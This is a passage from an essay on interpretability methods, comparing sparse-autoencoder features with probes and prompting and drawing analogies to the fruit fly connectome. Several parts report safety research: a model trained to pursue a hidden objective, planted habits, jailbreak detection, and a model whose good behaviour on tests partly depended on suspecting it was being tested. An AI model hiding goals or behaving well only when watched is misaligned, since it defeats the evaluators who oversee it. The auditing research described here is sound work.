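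Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a related argument about AI in 2025. They thought that years of work on the parts of neural networks had produced too little, and that this was to be expected. They reasoned that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules, and that a model that takes up a vast amount of storage may have no accurate explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended working from the top down, starting with properties of the whole system and the broad patterns of activity behind them.

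One method they favour is representation engineering. To find a direction for honesty, researchers run a model on prompts that call for honest answers and on matching prompts that call for dishonest ones. In its simplest form, the direction is the difference between the averages:

v = average activation (honest) − average activation (dishonest)

They can then measure how strongly a new activation points along v, or add a multiple of v to the model's activations to make it more honest. This takes minutes rather than months, and it can work even if no one knows which features or neurons contribute to v.

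This method is fast, but v captures everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. If the dishonest prompts all ask the model to play a character, v may partly represent role-playing. Treating v as a direction for honesty would then be the same kind of mistake as labelling a "coff" feature "coffee", and finding it would take the same kind of test. Even if v changes the model's answers as intended, it only shows where to intervene, not the steps by which the model decides what to say.

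Their argument from size is strong against the idea of a complete explanation that one person could understand, but weaker against partial explanations. An explanation can leave out nearly everything and still be right about one behaviour, as the clock procedure is.

### Why these accounts still needed the units

People who make catalogues can reply that most of these explanations depended on data about units. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, first tried to understand line-breaking without features, by training probes and swapping activations, and report that this "turned out poorly". They learned what to look for from the features. Before that, they hadn't known that the model keeps the current count separate from the line width, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. They had also looked for quantities along straight lines and not along curves. A straight-line probe could predict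 the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), so its success didn't reveal the curve.

The features were not enough, either. Before testing them on specially constructed texts, the researchers had dozens that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and they could not tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. They conclude that features can describe a computation truly but break it into needlessly many pieces, a problem they call a "complexity tax". In this case, the list of features led them to the curve, which gave a simpler account.

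The other cases support a narrower version of the reply. Mante and colleagues needed recordings from many neurons, Nanda and colleagues needed the network's weights, and the Jacobian lens requires slopes calculated through every layer above the one it reads. None of them needed a dictionary of labelled features, so their success mainly supports the need for access to the units, not for a catalogue of them.

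The study of behaviour and the theory of learning rely least on identifying a network's units. They can rule out bad explanations and predict what systems of a given kind will do, but they are also the least able to predict the effect of changing a particular part of a particular model. For example, a clock network and a pizza network can have the same objective and training data and give the same correct answers. Zhong and colleagues had to examine the networks' internals to find out why one of them gave its answer to 10 plus 4 with lower confidence.

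## What catalogues have been good for

People mostly use catalogues to find things, such as the next neuron in a pathway, or to compare one system with another. Some also use them to help explain a particular behaviour, but few expect them to explain a whole brain or a whole model. A fair way to judge a catalogue for each purpose is to look at what people have done with it and ask whether they needed it.

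### The fly map as a search tool

Before the 2024 map of the fly's brain, tracing the anatomy of a single circuit could take a student's entire PhD. The Transmitter's *One year of FlyWire* quotes the biologist Anita Devineni as saying that researchers can now do it "with a few clicks".

The map also reduces the number of experiments researchers need to run. Fly researchers keep large collections of genetically modified fly lines, each of which lets them switch a different small set of neurons on or off. They used to test many lines to find one that changed a behaviour. Now, someone who knows one relevant neuron can look up the neurons it connects to and test only the lines that control them.

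The map of the fruit fly brain has more than 100,000 labels for its cells, according to FlyWire (2025). The Brown Daily Herald's *Complete map of fly brain provides a fruitful resource for neuroscientists* (2024) reports that over 30 publications had used the map before the labelling was finished. Of the nine papers that introduced it, seven showed how researchers were already using it, according to BrainFacts' *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome*.

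A study of feeding in flies shows how searching the map can lead to an experiment. Biologists knew which neurons detect sugar and which motor neurons extend the fly's proboscis, but very little about the neurons between them. In 2022 Philip Shiu, Gabriella Sterne and colleagues used an early version of the map to trace connections from the sugar-sensing neurons through three intermediate layers to the motor neurons. They then used flies in which they could control particular neurons along this route. Activating most of these neurons made the fly extend its proboscis, and silencing them impaired its response to sugar.

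The map showed the candidate neurons and their order, but it didn't show the effect of hunger. The researchers found that hunger strengthens the signal at certain neurons in the first intermediate layer. They also found that a bitter taste inhibits neurons just before the motor neurons, so a fly can taste sugar and still refuse the food. Together, the map and the experiments come close to explaining one simple decision, whether to eat.

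Karla Kaun's group at Brown University studies how rewarding alcohol is to hungry flies. The map also helped this group discover a "hidden neuron" responsible for the behaviour, The Brown Daily Herald reports. Theorists had long predicted that a ring of neurons could keep track of the direction an animal is facing, and fly connectomes let researchers identify the actual ring. The researchers knew what to look for, as an engineer would when searching the 6502 for an adder.

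Much of this evidence is testimony from people who like the map, some of whom helped build it, and none of it comes from a controlled comparison. Still, looking up a connection is surely faster than tracing it. One researcher whom The Transmitter interviewed compares the connectome to a road map, which shows the way but doesn't do the driving. The interviewees also name things they wish the map had, including electrical synapses and a reliable way to tell which neurons release neuropeptides.

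### Comparing brains and locating a disease

Researchers also use the fly map as a reference for other nervous systems. One group interviewed by The Transmitter uses the map's labels to sort the neurons of a male fly and pick out those that differ between the sexes. Another uses shape and connections to match neurons in the common fruit fly with those in a related species, *Drosophila yakuba*. Such comparisons can work even when nobody knows what the matched neurons do.

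Cell-type catalogues have helped researchers identify which cells a disease affects. Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain, but some survive much longer than others. In 2022 Tushar Kamath, Evan Macosko and colleagues measured gene activity in about 22,000 of these neurons, taken from people with and without the disease, and sorted them into ten types. One type, found in the lower part of the region and marked by activity of the gene AGTR1, was especially depleted in the patients. If the researchers had counted all dopamine neurons together, they would have seen only the overall loss.

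Sorting the cells into ten types shows which ones to study, but not why the vulnerable ones die. The vulnerable cells had unusual gene activity, which could as easily be a result of the disease as a cause. Inherited risk for Parkinson's was concentrated in genes active in these cells, which is a better clue because people inherit their risk long before they become ill.

### Features against simpler methods

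Comparing features with other methods is easier, because researchers can give every method the same task and score the results. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this for two tasks on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer tested, it took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE features.

The first task was to detect whether a text contained a concept. The score is the chance that a method rates a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gets 0.5. The second task was to steer the model into mentioning a concept while it followed an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was

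score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

with a score of 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A model that writes fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the instruction gets nothing.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
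| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Poor labels explain much of the weakness in detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But that only matched a method that counts words, and it did not improve steering. Prompting has an advantage in steering because companies train models to follow instructions, but the difference between averages, which lacks that advantage, also beat the SAE features.

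Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that these results understate how well SAEs can steer a model. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched a feature with a tag if the feature was active in many posts with that tag and few without it. They chose the steering strength separately for each feature. With the labels from several of the websites, steering came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but remained below prompting.

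This is good evidence that some features steer well once they have the right label. It is weaker evidence about typical features, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches and filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. Their concepts also differed from those behind the LoRA score and were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful in research than in a product.

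### Google DeepMind's test

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect whether a user wants something harmful, a task closer to practical safety work. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and tested them on others. To make the task harder, they included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

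An ordinary linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of all the activations, was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The researchers had hoped that SAE features would do well on these, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. But a detector with a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training examples. One with about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

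Linear probes also did worse on the new jailbreaks when applied to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority because of these results, similar failures elsewhere and the known flaws of features. It still expected SAEs to help with debugging puzzling behaviour.

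Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed about what the test shows, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce detectors that generalise better than an ordinary probe. DeepMind's side replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concept. Both points can be true. The test gives little evidence about whether the features are real, but it does show that someone who wants to detect harmful requests should use a probe.

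### Concepts that nobody named in advance

In all of these tests, the researchers knew which concept they wanted. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that this is why SAEs did badly. If a concept is known, someone can collect examples and train a probe to detect it, or ask a model about it. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about the concept than the activations it came from, so the SAE starts at a disadvantage. But researchers can only train a probe for a concept they have already thought of, and an SAE's dictionary gives them thousands of candidates that may include new ones.

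Their main example is research by Movva and others on what makes people click on news headlines. A traditional study starts with a guess, such as that negative headlines attract more readers. Movva and colleagues instead trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected features that predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. The SAE had features for protests, economic inequality and cats. Peng and colleagues also count tracing how Claude rhymes and adds as discovery, because the researchers didn't know beforehand which concepts the model would use.

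The distinction fits the results well, although Peng and colleagues drew it after most of the results were in. It also relies on comparing SAEs with methods that were never meant for discovery. An SAE may be better than a probe at suggesting unknown concepts but no better than reading the data.

### Whether simpler methods find the same things

Features did help Smith and colleagues notice an unexpected difference in formatting between their harmful and harmless prompts, which came from different collections. For example, the prompts differed in whether they ended in brackets. A detector could have learned the formatting instead of the harm, so they removed the differences. They thought they could plausibly have found the problem without SAEs, given more time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) supports this, since simple methods gave similar results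 to SAEs in finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data.

The best-known attempt to find something hidden in a model is a 2025 study by Marks and others. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked auditors to discover it. The auditors' tools included conversations with the model, its training data and SAE features. Features seemed useful at first, but Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, had proved to be a good baseline. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without looking inside the model than he and his colleagues had realised. This approach requires access to the training data.

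Marks thinks features may be most valuable in a situation that Peng and colleagues' distinction leaves out, when researchers know the concept but have no examples that isolate it. Suppose a program has to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women. The program may learn to detect gender instead of profession. Researchers can't train a separate gender detector on this data, but they can read the labels of the features the program uses and remove those about gender.

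Marks and colleagues had shown that this works. Later, simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks takes this to mean that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that the method will succeed on harder tasks. He still thinks the argument for the method is sound.

Anthropic has also used features in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, its researchers looked for features whose activity on tests of misbehaviour had increased during training. Some of these responded to fake or suspicious content. Suppressing such features made the model misbehave more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour partly depended on suspecting a test. The model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested, so researchers could detect its suspicion without the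 features, but the features let them weaken it and see what changed.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes maths problems on which the model worked out one answer but kept writing another, in an increasingly agitated tone. A feature labelled as panic and anxiety was active in these passages. The label fits the text, but a reader would have noticed the agitation without it, and we can't tell from the label whether the agitation is more than a style of writing.

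Features could be more useful for discovery if they described whole answers. Many ordinary features respond to particular words, so a long conversation produces an unmanageable list of them. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average a model's activations over a single turn in a conversation and train an SAE on the averages. In one example, a model had claimed that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when it is 88. One of the new features was labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the ordinary SAE's features covered only digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues chose this example because the contrast was clear. Features like this could help someone find the mistakes in a long transcript, although a language model that had read the transcript might also be able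 to point them out.

### Browsing a dictionary as a map

People can discover something in a dictionary only if they come across it, which is unlikely in a list of tens of thousands of entries. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, a tool that turns the list into a map. It converts each feature's label into a vector, so that labels with similar meanings lie close together. It then arranges the features in two dimensions at several levels of detail. The top level shows a few representative features, and the user can select some to see the features they represent.

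Marcílio-Jr and Eler tried it on 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small language model. They found a large group of features for punctuation and, within it, a rare one for dashes and list markers. In another area, one representative feature led to 20 others, which separated into programming symbols, placeholders and list separators. This walk-through shows that the tool can organise a dictionary sensibly. They didn't measure whether people find more, or find things faster, with the tool than by searching the labels.

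The map shows similarities between labels, so mistakes in the labels carry over to it. The feature that responds to "coffin" but has the label "references to coffee" would probably appear among the drinks. For example, one group in the walk-through may partly reflect how Marcílio-Jr and Eler asked for the labels, rather than what SmolLM2 represents. They gave a language model passages in which double angle brackets marked the word that activated the feature. Some of the labels mention the brackets, and the group includes double angle brackets as a concept.

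### One set of labels for several models

Comparing two language models is harder than comparing two flies, because each model usually has its own dictionary and someone has to label it from scratch. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes labelling one dictionary and using it for many models. Wu and Che train a single SAE on several models at once. For each piece of text, the SAE produces one list of feature activities, z, and a separate decoder for each model uses z to rebuild that model's activations.

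To add a new model, they keep z and its labels fixed and fit only a new decoder, D. If h is the new model's activation vector, the part that the atlas can't rebuild is

r = h − Dz

They then train a small second SAE on r. The first dictionary shows what the new model shares with the reference models, and the second lists what those models don't account for. The entries in the second dictionary still need labels. Biologists do something similar when they match a male fly's neurons to a female's and study the ones left over.

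Wu and Che tested the method on two open models, Mistral and Qwen, each time using an atlas trained on four other models. They gave each model three odd habits, one at a time, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They then ranked the features in the second dictionary by how much more active each was in conversations that showed the habit than in others. A feature for the planted habit ranked first in all six runs. For Mistral, the best relevant feature ranked only twelfth in an ordinary SAE and ninth in a dictionary trained on a pair of models. Suppressing the six highest-ranked directions in the second dictionary eliminated the habits but could make the answers generic.

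The comparison shows that removing what the models share makes a new habit easier to isolate. It doesn't show that the method would find a habit nobody had noticed, because the ranking requires conversations in which the habit appears. The models showed their habits in every one of these conversations, so anyone who read the answers would have noticed the mousse.

There is also some evidence that the shared features do similar things in new models. When Wu and Che strengthened features linked to refusing requests, Mistral's refusals of 100 harmful prompts rose from 28% to 58% and Qwen's from 74% to 98%. Neither model refused any of the harmless prompts it was given.

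When the researchers examined Qwen without planting anything, the atlas rebuilt the model's activations poorly. Replacing the original activations with the reconstruction disturbed Qwen's predictions about seven times as much as when Qwen had been one of the models used to train an atlas. The features left over included some for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law and order. Suppressing these features reduced the share of answers framed in terms of law and order from 100% to 42% on a selected set of social questions, and hardly changed unrelated answers.

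This finding is about how Qwen differs from four particular models, and Wu and Che warn that the same features might have counted as shared in an atlas trained on models more like Qwen. The method can also miss problems that the reference models have in common. If they all flatter their users, a new model that does the same won't stand out.
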